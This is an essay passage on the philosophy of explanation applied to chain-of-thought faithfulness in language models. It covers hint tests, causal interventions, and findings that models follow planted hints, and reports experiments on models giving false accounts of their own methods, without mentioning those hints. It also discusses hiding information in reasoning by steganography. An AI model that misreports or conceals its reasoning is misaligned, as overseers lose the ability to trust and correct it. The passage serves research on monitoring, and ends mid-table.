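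Kitcher and Salmon conclude that van Fraassen faces a dilemma. If he leaves the relevance relation unrestricted, anything can explain anything. If he restricts it, he has to accept that theories can have an objective virtue other than fitting what we observe. He cannot easily accept this, because he holds that explanatory power is a matter of usefulness to us and that science aims only at theories that are correct about observable things.

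Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen had already restricted the relevance relation, a point they credit to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines the candidate factors, and the questioner's interests then select among them. Since accepted science does not recognise that the planets influence our deaths, we should reject the astrological question instead of grading answers to it. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstood the role of context.

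Lloyd and Anderson add that believers in objective relevance can do no better in practice, because they too have to consult the best available theories to find out what is relevant. In their example, a man who denies that smoking explains a case of lung cancer needs scientific grounds for his denial, and his tarot reader's word is not enough.

This defence of van Fraassen seems adequate, but it weakens his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the theory now relies heavily on accepted science to distinguish what explains from what does not. The theory gives little guidance when scientists disagree about whether a model explains something, rather than about whether the model is true.

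An overseer has less knowledge to rely on than a doctor. Doctors know which factors are relevant to lung cancer, but researchers are still working out what happens inside a language model between the prompt and the answer. The overseer can make up for some of this by deleting the note and running the model again, but she has to decide beforehand that she is looking for a cause.

A change to the example shows why this decision matters. Suppose that the note gives the correct perimeter, 30, and that the model copies it but writes out the derivation by Pythagoras. Every statement in the derivation is true, and together they prove that the perimeter is 30 rather than any other number. The trace is a perfect answer to "why 30?" if the relevance relation is that of a proof to its conclusion, but it is no answer if the relation is that of a cause to its effect. Van Fraassen's account allows either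 relation, so it does not by itself determine whether the trace is a good explanation. The overseer's interests determine which question she asks, but once she has specified that she wants to know what produced the output, the facts about the model determine which answers are correct.

### Explaining something to someone

Van Fraassen says much more about questions than about whether the people who ask them come to understand anything. Peter Achinstein gave understanding a central place in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983). He regards explaining as an act we perform by speaking or writing, like warning or promising. Someone who explains a thing intends to make it understandable, and believes that their words express a correct answer to the question. In an example that Salmon repeats, a doctor explains why John feels ill by saying, "He drank too much last night." If John's wife used the same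 sentence to criticise him, it would not be an explanation.

On Achinstein's view, it is doubtful whether a chain of thought is an explanation. The model writes "I will follow the note" while working out an answer, much as people jot down figures while doing a sum, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. But an overseer can use the sentence to explain the answer to a colleague. A company that shows its users a summary under a heading such as "how the model reached this answer" also comes much closer to explaining.

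Achinstein distinguishes correct explanations from good ones. A correct explanation gives a true answer to the question, but it can still be bad for an audience that cannot follow it or wanted a different kind of answer. A good explanation must follow instructions that suit the audience, such as to name a cause or to describe what happens at the level of atoms. Achinstein argues that no single set of instructions suits every audience, even within science.

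He illustrates this with Ernest Rutherford's 1911 explanation of how atoms scatter alpha particles. Rutherford derived a formula for the scattering by assuming that an atom's positive charge is concentrated in a tiny nucleus. Achinstein thinks that an explanation without the nucleus could have satisfied all the usual philosophical criteria and still been worse, because physicists at the time wanted to explain the scattering at the subatomic level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the nucleus may instead belong in the explanation because of what atoms are like, regardless of anybody's interests. The note in the triangle example supports this suggestion, because it made the difference between 32 and 30 whether or not an overseer is interested in it.

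Salmon objects that Achinstein assumes what a theory of explanation should explain. According to Achinstein, we understand why Nero fiddled if we know that "the reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy" is a correct answer. Salmon asks how Nero's happiness must be related to his fiddling for this answer to be correct. It is also true that Caesar was assassinated on the Ides of March, but that is not why Nero fiddled. Achinstein tried to answer this objection, but Salmon did not think he had succeeded.

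In *Scientific Explanation: Putting Communication First* (2016), Angela Potochnik avoids the difficulty by arguing that explanations must both depict what is responsible for the thing explained and be able to produce understanding in their human audience. She thinks that philosophers have concentrated on the first requirement and mostly ignored the second or treated it as a side issue. Her view seems similar to Illari's, that good explanations satisfy both ontic and epistemic norms, but Potochnik is particularly concerned with communication and argues that the audience's role is central to any satisfactory account of explanation.

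Part of her case, here and in her other work, is that the causes of most events are too numerous and entangled to present in full. An explanation has to pick out some pattern among them, and which pattern gives people understanding depends on what they are trying to find out. Suppose two people want to know why the model answered 32. One maintains the software that assembles the prompts, and she needs to know about the note. The other trains models, and she needs to know what in the training led the model to follow a note over its own arithmetic. Both explanations can be true, but each would be of little use to the other person.

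Craver could reply that this is the kind of selection he calls "downstream", since both explanations draw on the same causes and the facts about those causes do not depend on who is asking. Potochnik need not deny this. But those facts do not determine which causes to mention, and an overseer has no text to read or judge until somebody chooses. To that extent, she is right that we cannot leave the audience out.

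### Can a false account produce understanding?

If the purpose of explanation is understanding, we need to know whether a false explanation could provide it. On a factive view of understanding, a person understands why something happened only if the account she has grasped is true, or nearly true. Michael Strevens takes this view in *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), where he holds that to understand a phenomenon scientifically is to grasp a correct explanation of it. On this view, Jon's students do not understand the action potential, however well they have learned his lecture about black holes.

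In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), Kareem Khalifa defends a similar view, on which the explanation has to be at least approximately true. He adds that understanding comes in degrees. It improves as we grasp more of the correct explanations of a phenomenon, and as our grasp becomes more like scientific knowledge, which involves comparing an explanation with its rivals. On this view, an overseer who checked whether an arithmetic slip could have produced the answer 32 would understand that answer better than one who accepted trace A at first sight.

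Scientists often explain things using assumptions they know to be false, which is a difficulty for factive views. Textbooks explain how gases behave by treating the molecules as points that do not attract one another, although real molecules take up room and do attract one another. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". She argues that they improve our understanding by drawing attention to features that the ideal case shares with the real one. She has also used the example of Copernicus, who wrongly thought that the earth moved around the sun in a circle. His theory still greatly advanced understanding beyond theories that had the sun moving around the earth.

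In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they know how to use, provided that the explanation fits the evidence and is consistent. The theory does not have to be true. In a paper with Victor Gijsbers, he proposed that what matters is whether a representation is effective, meaning that it reliably leads to successes such as correct predictions and practical applications. Newton's theory of gravity is not strictly true, but engineers still rely on it, and it would be odd to say that they have no understanding of why satellites stay in orbit.

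Defenders of factive views can accept these examples but interpret them differently. In *Depth* (2008), Strevens argued that an idealisation indicates which factors make no difference. A textbook that ignores the size of the molecules correctly conveys that their size hardly affects how the pressure of an ordinary gas varies with its volume. On this interpretation, the explanation is accurate about everything that matters. Copernicus is harder to interpret this way, because he meant what he said about circles, but Khalifa could point out that the central claim, that the earth moves around the sun, was close enough to the truth.

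An overseer does not need to settle this dispute to judge the traces. A trace might read, "I looked up the perimeter in the note and copied it." Taken literally, this is probably false, because a language model does not look things up as a person does, and the "copying" is a long series of numerical operations. But the details it gets wrong made no difference to whether the model answered 32 or 30, so the sentence is a reasonable idealisation.

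Trace C is wrong about the one thing that made the difference, so Strevens would say it is false where it matters. It is not a felicitous falsehood in Elgin's sense, because it highlights a slip over the hypotenuse that the real process did not contain. It is also not effective in de Regt's sense, because it would mislead an overseer about what the model does without the note.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher uses idealisation to defend methods for explaining opaque AI systems. One such method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records how the system's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula holds only for inputs close to the original. Critics say the formula works completely differently from the system, so it provides only a rationale for the output, not a genuine explanation. Fleisher replies that we should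 regard the formula as an idealised scientific model. It misrepresents the system in many respects, as the textbook account misrepresents a gas, but it can still help people understand why the system produced its output by showing which features of the input mattered.

This is a good reply to the claim that explanations of this kind could never work, but it does not show that chains of thought do. LIME derives its formula from experiments on the system, and its users can measure how well the formula fits. A model writes its chain of thought while answering, without any such fitting. Physicists also know roughly when they can treat molecules as points and when they can't, such as at very high pressures. The reader of a chain of thought does not know which parts are harmless simplifications unless someone has compared it with the model's behaviour.

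### The feeling of understanding

People usually judge whether they have understood something by whether it feels clear. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, even though scientists and laypeople take it as a sign of one. He attributes the feeling partly to two well-studied psychological biases. Overconfidence is the tendency to be surer of our judgements than their accuracy warrants. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that we could have predicted it.

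Trout also notes that many false theories in the history of science gave their supporters a strong sense of understanding. He concludes that this feeling is a valid cue to genuine understanding only if the explanation is accurate. An overseer therefore cannot use the feeling to tell whether a trace is accurate. She is also prone to hindsight bias, because she usually knows the model's answer when she judges the reasoning that precedes it. If she knows that the answer is 32, steps that lead to 32 may seem natural to her.

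In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil report 12 studies of how well people judge their own understanding. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and then rated how well they understood 48 things, many of them devices such as zips and helicopters. For four of the devices, they then wrote a detailed, step-by-step explanation of how each worked and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question about a critical part of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation, giving further ratings along the way.

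The students' average rating fell after they tried to write the explanations. Apparently they had believed they could explain the devices until they had to do it. Their ratings of their current understanding rose again after they read the expert's explanations, so they had not simply become more cautious with the scale.

Rozenblit and Keil called this an illusion of explanatory depth. Later studies in the series found it much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, the plots of films and how to bake biscuits. It was strongest for things with visible mechanisms, and Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they can work out while looking at a device for knowledge they already have. A chain of thought also shows its steps, which might encourage a similar mistake, but these experiments did not test that.

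The experiments show that people can feel they understand a mechanism when they cannot say how it works. But the experiments also did not give anyone a false explanation to read, so they do not show that a false text produces this feeling as easily as a true one, though Trout's historical examples suggest that some false texts do.

In a reply to Trout, de Regt agreed that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide but denied that this discredits understanding as an aim of science. He distinguished the feeling from the ability to use a theory, which other people can test. An overseer can likewise test her own understanding by writing down what she predicts would happen if the note were absent, then running the model without it to check.

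However, what people find explanatory is not arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tania Lombrozo's finding that people prefer explanations that appeal to stable relationships, which hold as circumstances change. It also cites evidence from Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng that people prefer to describe a cause at the level that makes the greatest difference to the probability of the effect. This difference is Δp = Pr(E | C) − Pr(E | not-C), where C is the cause and E is the effect.

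Suppose that the model answers 32 in 90% of runs with a note reading 32 and in no other runs, and that a fifth of all notes read 32. Then Δp is 0.9 for "a note reading 32" but only 0.18 for "a note". If Lien and Cheng are right, people will prefer the description that includes the figure, which is also more informative. But such preferences can only help a reader choose among causes she has heard of. Trace C does not mention the note, so even a reader who is good at judging explanations could accept it.

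### What each view requires of a text

A factive communicative view already contains an ontic condition. On such a view, an explanation of the answer 32 succeeds only if it enables the overseer to understand why the model gave that answer. She understands this only if the account she has grasped is true, or near enough, and the account is true only if it is accurate about what the answer depended on. So the explanation succeeds only if it is accurate about what the answer depended on, which is what the weaker ontic thesis requires.

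Achinstein reaches the same conclusion by appealing to knowledge. He says a person understands something only if she knows of some proposition that it is a correct answer to the question. Nobody can know that a false proposition is correct, so a false answer cannot give her understanding, even if the person who gave it sincerely believed it and was explaining in Achinstein's sense.

An accurate text, such as the printout, may still produce no understanding in anyone. On a factive communicative view, an explanation must therefore be accurate about what the answer depended on, and the audience must be able to grasp it.

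If an explanation succeeds merely by making its audience feel that they understand, it need not meet any ontic condition. Trace C would then be a good explanation for any reader who does not notice the false hypotenuse. She may lose the feeling if she later finds out about the note, but on this view we have no grounds for saying that the explanation was bad while the feeling lasted. The plausible but unfaithful explanation in Jacovi and Goldberg's courtroom would also count as a success, so long as the judge was satisfied.

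De Regt's view lies between these two. He requires an account to be effective rather than true, and what counts as effective depends on what the overseer wants to do with it. If she only wants to predict how the model will answer the same prompt again, trace C is effective, because it leads her to expect 32. Once she deletes the note, it will lead her to the wrong prediction. The more ways she can change the prompt, the harder it is for a false account of what the answer depends on to keep giving correct predictions.

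## Which causes a chain of thought could report

An overseer who wants a trace to be accurate about what the answer depended on still has to decide which kind of dependence she means, because a trace can be right about one and wrong about another. The answer 32 depended on the note in the prompt and on calculations inside the network, and it may also have depended on words the model wrote before answering.

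The influence of the prompt is the easiest to study from outside. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model's decision and its explanation with two equations:

Y = f(X, U_Y)

Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

Here X is the prompt, Y is the decision and Z is the explanation. U_Y and U_Z are the other factors that affect Y and Z, such as the model's general tendencies and random noise. Researchers usually cannot observe these factors, but they can make one controlled change to the prompt and run the model again. They then check whether the explanation mentions the change when, and only when, the change altered the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) similarly compares how much each concept in a question affects the answer with how often the model's explanations imply that it did.

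Y appears in the second equation because the model is explaining a decision it has already made. With a chain of thought, the model first writes Z in response to X, then produces Y from X and Z together. A note in the prompt can therefore affect the answer through the chain of thought, or directly, because the note is still in the model's input when it answers.

Researchers study how the text influences the answer by altering the text. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), they slightly change the numbers in a reasoning step, make the model answer, and check whether its answer changes. The paper calls a step "true thinking" if it has a real effect on the answer and "decorative thinking" if it has hardly any. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, such edits test how the answer depends on the text, not how a model comes to produce an explanation of an answer that is already fixed.

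A network also runs again for every token it writes, doing many calculations each time, and an account of those calculations can be right or wrong. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish a language model, which takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token, from a language model system, which includes the software that chooses tokens and may include other tools. On their terms, reading a chain of thought is a way of explaining the system, while mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, explains the model.

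Some researchers think a test of faithfulness has to examine the inside of the network. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argue that changing only the prompt and observing the output measures whether a model is consistent with itself, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, reply that if changing an input changes the output, we have learned that the model's reasoning depends on that input. This seems right, and an overseer who maintains the prompts may not need to know how the note's influence passed through the network.

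### A cause of the answer and a description of it

Explanations are not usually among the causes of what they explain. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations do not make nerve cells fire, and a doctor's report on an ulcer did not produce the ulcer. But a chain of thought may or may not cause the answer, and it may or may not describe the answer's causes truly, which gives four combinations:

- The trace causes the answer and describes its causes truly. There is no note, and the model works out that the hypotenuse is 13 and uses the 13 to reach 30. If someone changes the figure to 14, the model answers 31.
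- The trace causes the answer but misdescribes its causes. The note leads the model to write a hypotenuse of 15, as in trace C, and the model then adds up the sides it has written and gets 32.
- The trace does not cause the answer but describes its causes truly. The model settles on 32 when it reads the note, then writes trace A. It would answer 32 even if someone deleted the trace.
- The trace neither causes the answer nor describes its causes truly. The note gives the correct figure, 30, and the model copies it but writes out the derivation by Pythagoras. Altering the derivation makes no difference.

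*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) gives a human example of the last combination. Someone who has to show their work for 4 + 7 may remember the answer and then write down steps that justify it but did not produce it.

On Craver's stronger thesis, a trace counts for being a cause, so the explanation would include the first two traces but not the third, although everything in the third is true. On the weaker thesis, what matters is whether the trace's statements are true, so the first and third traces do better. The weaker thesis is more useful to an overseer, because she would look for an arithmetic slip if she followed the second trace, whereas the third would direct her to the note.

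However, the second trace is partly accurate. The model did get 32 by adding 5, 12 and 15, so the trace is accurate about how the answer depended on the text, but it is misleading about where the 15 came from. Barez and colleagues describe a similar real case. Researchers added the hint "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem, and the model wrote a derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and arrived at 4. An analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8.

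Siegel and colleagues draw a related distinction between explanatory and causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision-making process. Causal faithfulness also requires the model's answer to depend on the written reasoning, so the model must write the reasoning before the answer. Of the four cases above, the first and third have explanatory faithfulness, but only the first has causal faithfulness.

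They recommend measuring dependence separately. First, it may be hard to make models depend on their written reasoning for some tasks, especially as more capable models learn to do without it. Second, an answer can depend on a text that does not inform its reader. A model might come to use words differently from people, or training might lead it to hide information in innocent-looking text (steganography). For example, a trace about gardening could store an intermediate figure in the number of words in each sentence. The answer could depend entirely on this trace, but an ordinary reader could not tell from it how the model reached that answer.

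### Testing an account by swapping values

An account of what happens inside a network is harder to check, but causal abstraction is one way to do it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables with equations that give the value of each in terms of the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. A neural network is a causal model with a huge number of variables, and a human-readable account of the network can be a causal model with only a few.

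Suppose that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and somebody proposes that it does so through an intermediate sum, S:

S = a + b

T = S + c

When the inputs are the triangle's sides, 5, 12 and 13, S is 17 and the total T is 30. The account also predicts what T would be if S were different. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, S is 7. If we replace the 17 with this 7 and leave c at 13, the account predicts a total of 20.

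To test the prediction, researchers must first propose which internal states of the network hold S. They run the network on 3, 4 and 5 and record those states. Then they run it on 5, 12 and 13, overwrite the same states with the recorded ones, and check the total. This is an interchange intervention, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines as the output for one input with chosen variables set to the values they would have had for another. If the network gives 20, the account passes the test. If it still gives 30, the answer probably does not depend on those states. A result of 12 would suggest that the states hold the complete total, and 14 would suggest that they hold the sum of the last two numbers.

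But a single result of 20 is weak evidence, because a network that began by adding the first and third numbers could also give 20 (3 + 5 + 12). Swapping in states from a run on 1, 2 and 9 would distinguish the two accounts, since the proposed one predicts 16 and the other 22. An exact causal abstraction requires the network and the account to agree for every pair of inputs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large networks as aiming at approximate abstraction instead, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how good the approximation is by how accurately the account predicts the results of swaps. This measure gives a precise meaning to Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion that faithfulness comes in degrees.

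Researchers need to overwrite the states because a network may contain information that it does not use. For example, they could read a + b from an internal state that has no effect on the total. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for when a state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and researchers must be able to make the network misrepresent its input by inserting a state from another run.

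An account can be much coarser than this one and still make testable predictions. "The model gives whatever figure is in the note" has two variables, the figure in the note and the answer, and it predicts that changing the note to 40 will make the model answer 40. Trace A suggests this account, so an overseer can test it without examining the network's internals.

### Four requirements for a faithful chain of thought

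Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four requirements:

- Causal relevance: each step must make a difference to the answer. If we can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion must depend on the reasoning and not on some other factor, such as an ulterior motive.
- Completeness: the reasoning must disclose all the critical causes of the conclusion, though it need not match the internal computation step by step.
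- Soundness: the reasoning must follow the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

The first two are ambiguous. If "the reasoning" means the written text, trace A fails both whenever the model settled on 32 before writing it. If it means the process the text describes, trace A passes, because the answer depended on following the note. The negation test suggests the first interpretation, since it involves editing the text. But Barez and colleagues also say, in summarising their view, that an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. A text could do this without causing anything. An overseer who wants to know why the model answered 32 should use the second interpretation, or she will reject a true report because it came too late to affect the answer.

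Completeness alone is too easy to achieve, because a trace that copied out the entire prompt would mention the note. Siegel and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2 models. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions, asked the models to answer and explain their answers, and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the answers. When the largest model explained its answers afterwards, it omitted such a word in 24.1% of cases on a set of common-sense questions and in 29.3% on a set of sentence pairs, so its explanations of the common-sense answers looked better.

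They then calculated the correlation between how far an inserted word shifted the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation was 0.41 for the sentence pairs but only 0.08 for the common-sense questions. The explanations of the common-sense answers tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned words whether or not they mattered. The test looked only for the inserted word and would have missed a synonym, but it shows why a faithful explanation also has to leave out what didn't affect the answer. Barez and colleagues' scheme covers this with its requirement of causal relevance.

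Barez and colleagues write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because the model can itself reason incorrectly, but soon afterwards they call all four requirements "jointly necessary". These statements conflict, and the first is better. If the model really had mistaken the hypotenuse for 15, trace C would accurately report bad reasoning. A soundness requirement would count the trace as unfaithful, even though it would show an overseer exactly which mistake to correct. The requirement would also penalise a model for admitting that it had followed a note instead of its own arithmetic.

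Barez and colleagues suggest that we may want models whose reasoning is sound enough for people to learn from. That is a reasonable aim for people who build models, but it is a requirement on the reasoning, not on the report of it. Their example of a silent correction might provide a better argument for requiring soundness. A model writes that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16, then adds the other sides to "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right perimeter. The error is good evidence that the text does not show how the model reached its answer, but the trace is unfaithful because it leaves out the correction. If the model had written "16, no, 13", the trace would have contained the same error without misleading anyone.

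Kang and colleagues treat soundness more suitably, as a requirement for a trustworthy explanation, in which each step both helps produce the next and gives a reason to believe it. An overseer deciding whether to accept an answer needs to know whether the reasoning behind it is sound, as well as what caused it. She can judge soundness separately from whether the model is reporting its reasoning truly.

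### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

A well-known example of a mismatch between a model's report and its internal computation comes from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers studied how the model added 36 and 59 using attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a network contribute to its output. Some features worked like a lookup table, for instance for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and others calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits, carrying the one, and then adding the first digits.

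Barez and colleagues call this a failure of completeness and describe the account as "lossy, not false". That is correct if the features that calculated the sum carried a digit, because the model would then have left out one of the two methods it used. But if the network never carried a digit, the account is false, which is a more serious problem than omitting the lookup table.

Causal abstraction offers a way to test whether the network uses the school method. On that method, 6 + 9 gives 5 and a carried 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 gives 9, so the total is 95. Adding 31 and 52 involves no carry. If the network holds the carried digit in some internal state, replacing that state with the one from a run on 31 and 52 should change the answer from 95 to 85. If researchers can find no such state, the network probably does not use the school method.

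The model gave its account after answering, so the account is not a chain of thought that could have influenced the answer. The case shows that a model can describe a standard method when it used a different one, but not how often this happens in traces that models write before they answer, particularly on problems they cannot solve without writing something down.

### What "ontic" means for a network

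Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Salmon's term to define the explanations mechanistic interpretability should provide. They say these explanations are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, so they must concern the network itself, trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and yield predictions that could be wrong.

The two accounts of "ontic" differ slightly. In the paper that introduces the definition, ontic explanations "consist of real, physical entities". In *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), they should "refer to real entities within the model". The first resembles Craver's stronger thesis, and the second the weaker one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi need the weaker reading because they want to compare rival explanations of the same network.

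Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. In their terms, a researcher's explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, so that the intermediate values it gives for each layer of the network are close to the real ones. This is much stricter than what Siegel and colleagues mean by the same phrase. For example, two programs that add a, b and c and always give the same total have behavioural faithfulness to each other, but they lack explanatory faithfulness to each other if one adds a and b first and the other adds b and c first.

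No ordinary chain of thought could meet this standard, because none gives values for the network's layers. Trace A would not even be ontic in the sense of referring to entities within the model, because the note it refers to is in the prompt. Salmon's conception is broader. It also covers an event's causal history, and the answer's history includes the note. An overseer can therefore ask for an ontic explanation of the answer without asking for an account of the network.

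Requiring an explanation to report real causes also does not settle how much detail it should give. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a network depends partly on its readers' concepts and goals. Someone who needs a guarantee that a critical system is safe will want more precision than someone who only wants to monitor or steer it. They quote a remark that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision.

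### When testing a mechanism changes it

Looking inside a network does not guarantee an accurate account. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that two groups of researchers published explanations of how the same model performed the same task. Both explanations seemed valid, but the mechanisms they described were inconsistent with each other. Siegel and colleagues mention a method that was supposed to detect from a model's internal activity when it gave an answer it "knew" to be false. Later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

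An experiment can also change the mechanism it is supposed to measure, as Kang and colleagues found. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. They wrote 256 chains of thought in a standard format, with steps such as "511 + 30 = 541". In their first experiment, they changed a digit in one step, such as 511 to 611, and checked whether the next figure changed to match. On average, it did only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered figure about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

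When the model was allowed to continue writing after the change, it usually corrected the mistake, and did so explicitly in 44 of the 60 hand-labelled continuations. In 2 it carried the mistake through to a wrong answer, and in the other 14 it reached the right answer by inventing an unnecessary step or by ignoring what it had written. The model may therefore have used the figures in an ordinary run and stopped relying on one of them because it was wrong, so these results don't show that much of the chain was decoration.

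They tested this by recording the model's attention weights in runs with no altered figures, then forcing the model to use those weights while it read a chain that contained an altered figure. For the step they studied, the model followed the altered figure 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it could adjust its attention freely. The model followed the altered figure only 14.7% of the time when they imposed attention weights from other runs with altered figures, so freezing its attention did not alone cause the increase.

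These results suggest that editing a chain of thought can make a step look less important than it normally is. The evidence is narrow, since the attention experiment covered only one step in simple additions. Forcing a network into an unusual state can also make an unimportant component look important. Kang and colleagues cite work by Aleksandar Makelov and others showing that this can happen when an intervention activates a pathway the network does not ordinarily use.

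Experiments on the prompt have a similar weakness when an answer has more than one sufficient cause. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, point out that if a question already contains a good enough reason for an answer, adding a second, equally important reason will change little. In the triangle example, if two notes both read 32, removing either one would leave the answer at 32, so an overseer who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered.

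She can avoid this by removing both. Removing a note is also less likely to disturb the model than changing a digit in the middle of its reasoning. The prompt is still ordinary without the note, but a changed digit can make the trace contradict itself, which may cause the model to do something it otherwise wouldn't.

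## Leaving out a cause versus misreporting it

If the answer changes when the overseer removes the note, she knows that the note mattered. If the trace never mentions the note, it might be accurate but incomplete, or it might give a false account of how the model reached 32.

Peter Railton asked how an explanation can be good when it leaves out most of what happened. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), he described an ideal explanatory text, which would give the whole causal history of an event, the mechanism behind every link in it and the derivation of every law involved. An ideal text for the answer 32 would include the note, the user's question, every calculation in the network and the training that made the model likely to follow notes. Nobody has written such a text, and Railton did not think scientists were trying to. Real explanations supply explanatory information,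 which reduces our uncertainty about some part of the ideal text. "The model followed the note" supplies such information, although it omits almost all of the ideal text.

The ontic conception therefore does not by itself require an explanation to be complete. Salmon thought Railton's idea of an ideal text could also accommodate much of what van Fraassen says about context, because a questioner's interests can determine which part of the text she wants to hear.

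In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis held a similar view, that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. He listed ways this information can be unsatisfactory. It may be false, too limited, or not the kind the audience wanted. The explainer may also fail to correct a false belief the audience already has about the causes. For example, someone who reads trace B may assume that the model got its total by adding up the sides, and the trace contains nothing to correct that belief.

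If a chain of thought leaves out a cause, the reader stays as uncertain as she was, but if it misreports one, she becomes more confident in a false account of how the model reached its answer. Most measurements of faithfulness do not distinguish between these two failures.

### How a hint test works

Much of the evidence that chains of thought leave out causes comes from hint tests, which plant a clue in the prompt and check whether a model that follows the clue mentions it. Young used a version with four steps:

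1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Choose one of the wrong options at random, add a hint that points to it, and ask again.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model has changed its answer to the option in the hint.
4. In those cases only, decide whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the model acknowledges the hint. If a model follows the hint on 30 of 100 questions, only those 30 count. If it acknowledges the hint on 12 of them, its rate is 40%.

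Step 3 can go wrong because models sometimes change their answers between runs even without a hint. A change to the hinted option is less likely to happen by chance, but this will sometimes occur, and a model should not have to acknowledge a hint that had no effect on it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the features. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

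Young adapted the same six types of hint for his 12 open-weight models. Five added text to the prompt: a professor's opinion, a claim about the model's own earlier answer, an answer key in the question's metadata, a statement about what the automated grader expected, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. The sixth reordered the options so that the target answer always came first. The models followed the textual hints in 10,276 cases and acknowledged them in 69.7% of those, according to his main classifier. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters each differed by almost 25 percentage points.

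A model's overall rate of acknowledging hints is a poor predictor of whether it will acknowledge a particular one. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of hints overall but only 16.7% of those about its earlier answer. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a model given a helpful hint can find a valid argument for the answer without needing to mention the hint.

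Anthropic has reported that its recent models follow such hints too rarely for the test to be informative. But when researchers gave Chen and colleagues' hints to 30 models in 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, every model followed some wrong hints. All 30 were also more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, the researchers could read only summaries of the newest models' reasoning, and the summaries may have left out some acknowledgements.

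### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. He suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and his classifier used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

He tested how much the classifier matters by applying two of them to the same traces. The first searches the trace for phrases such as "the professor said". If it finds one, it counts the hint as acknowledged, and if not, it passes the trace to a jury of three language models. The second is Claude Sonnet 4, which judges every trace by whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depended on it. The first classifier gives an overall rate of 82.6% and the second 69.7%, and the gap is much wider for some hints:

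| Hint | Influenced cases | Phrase search and jury | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
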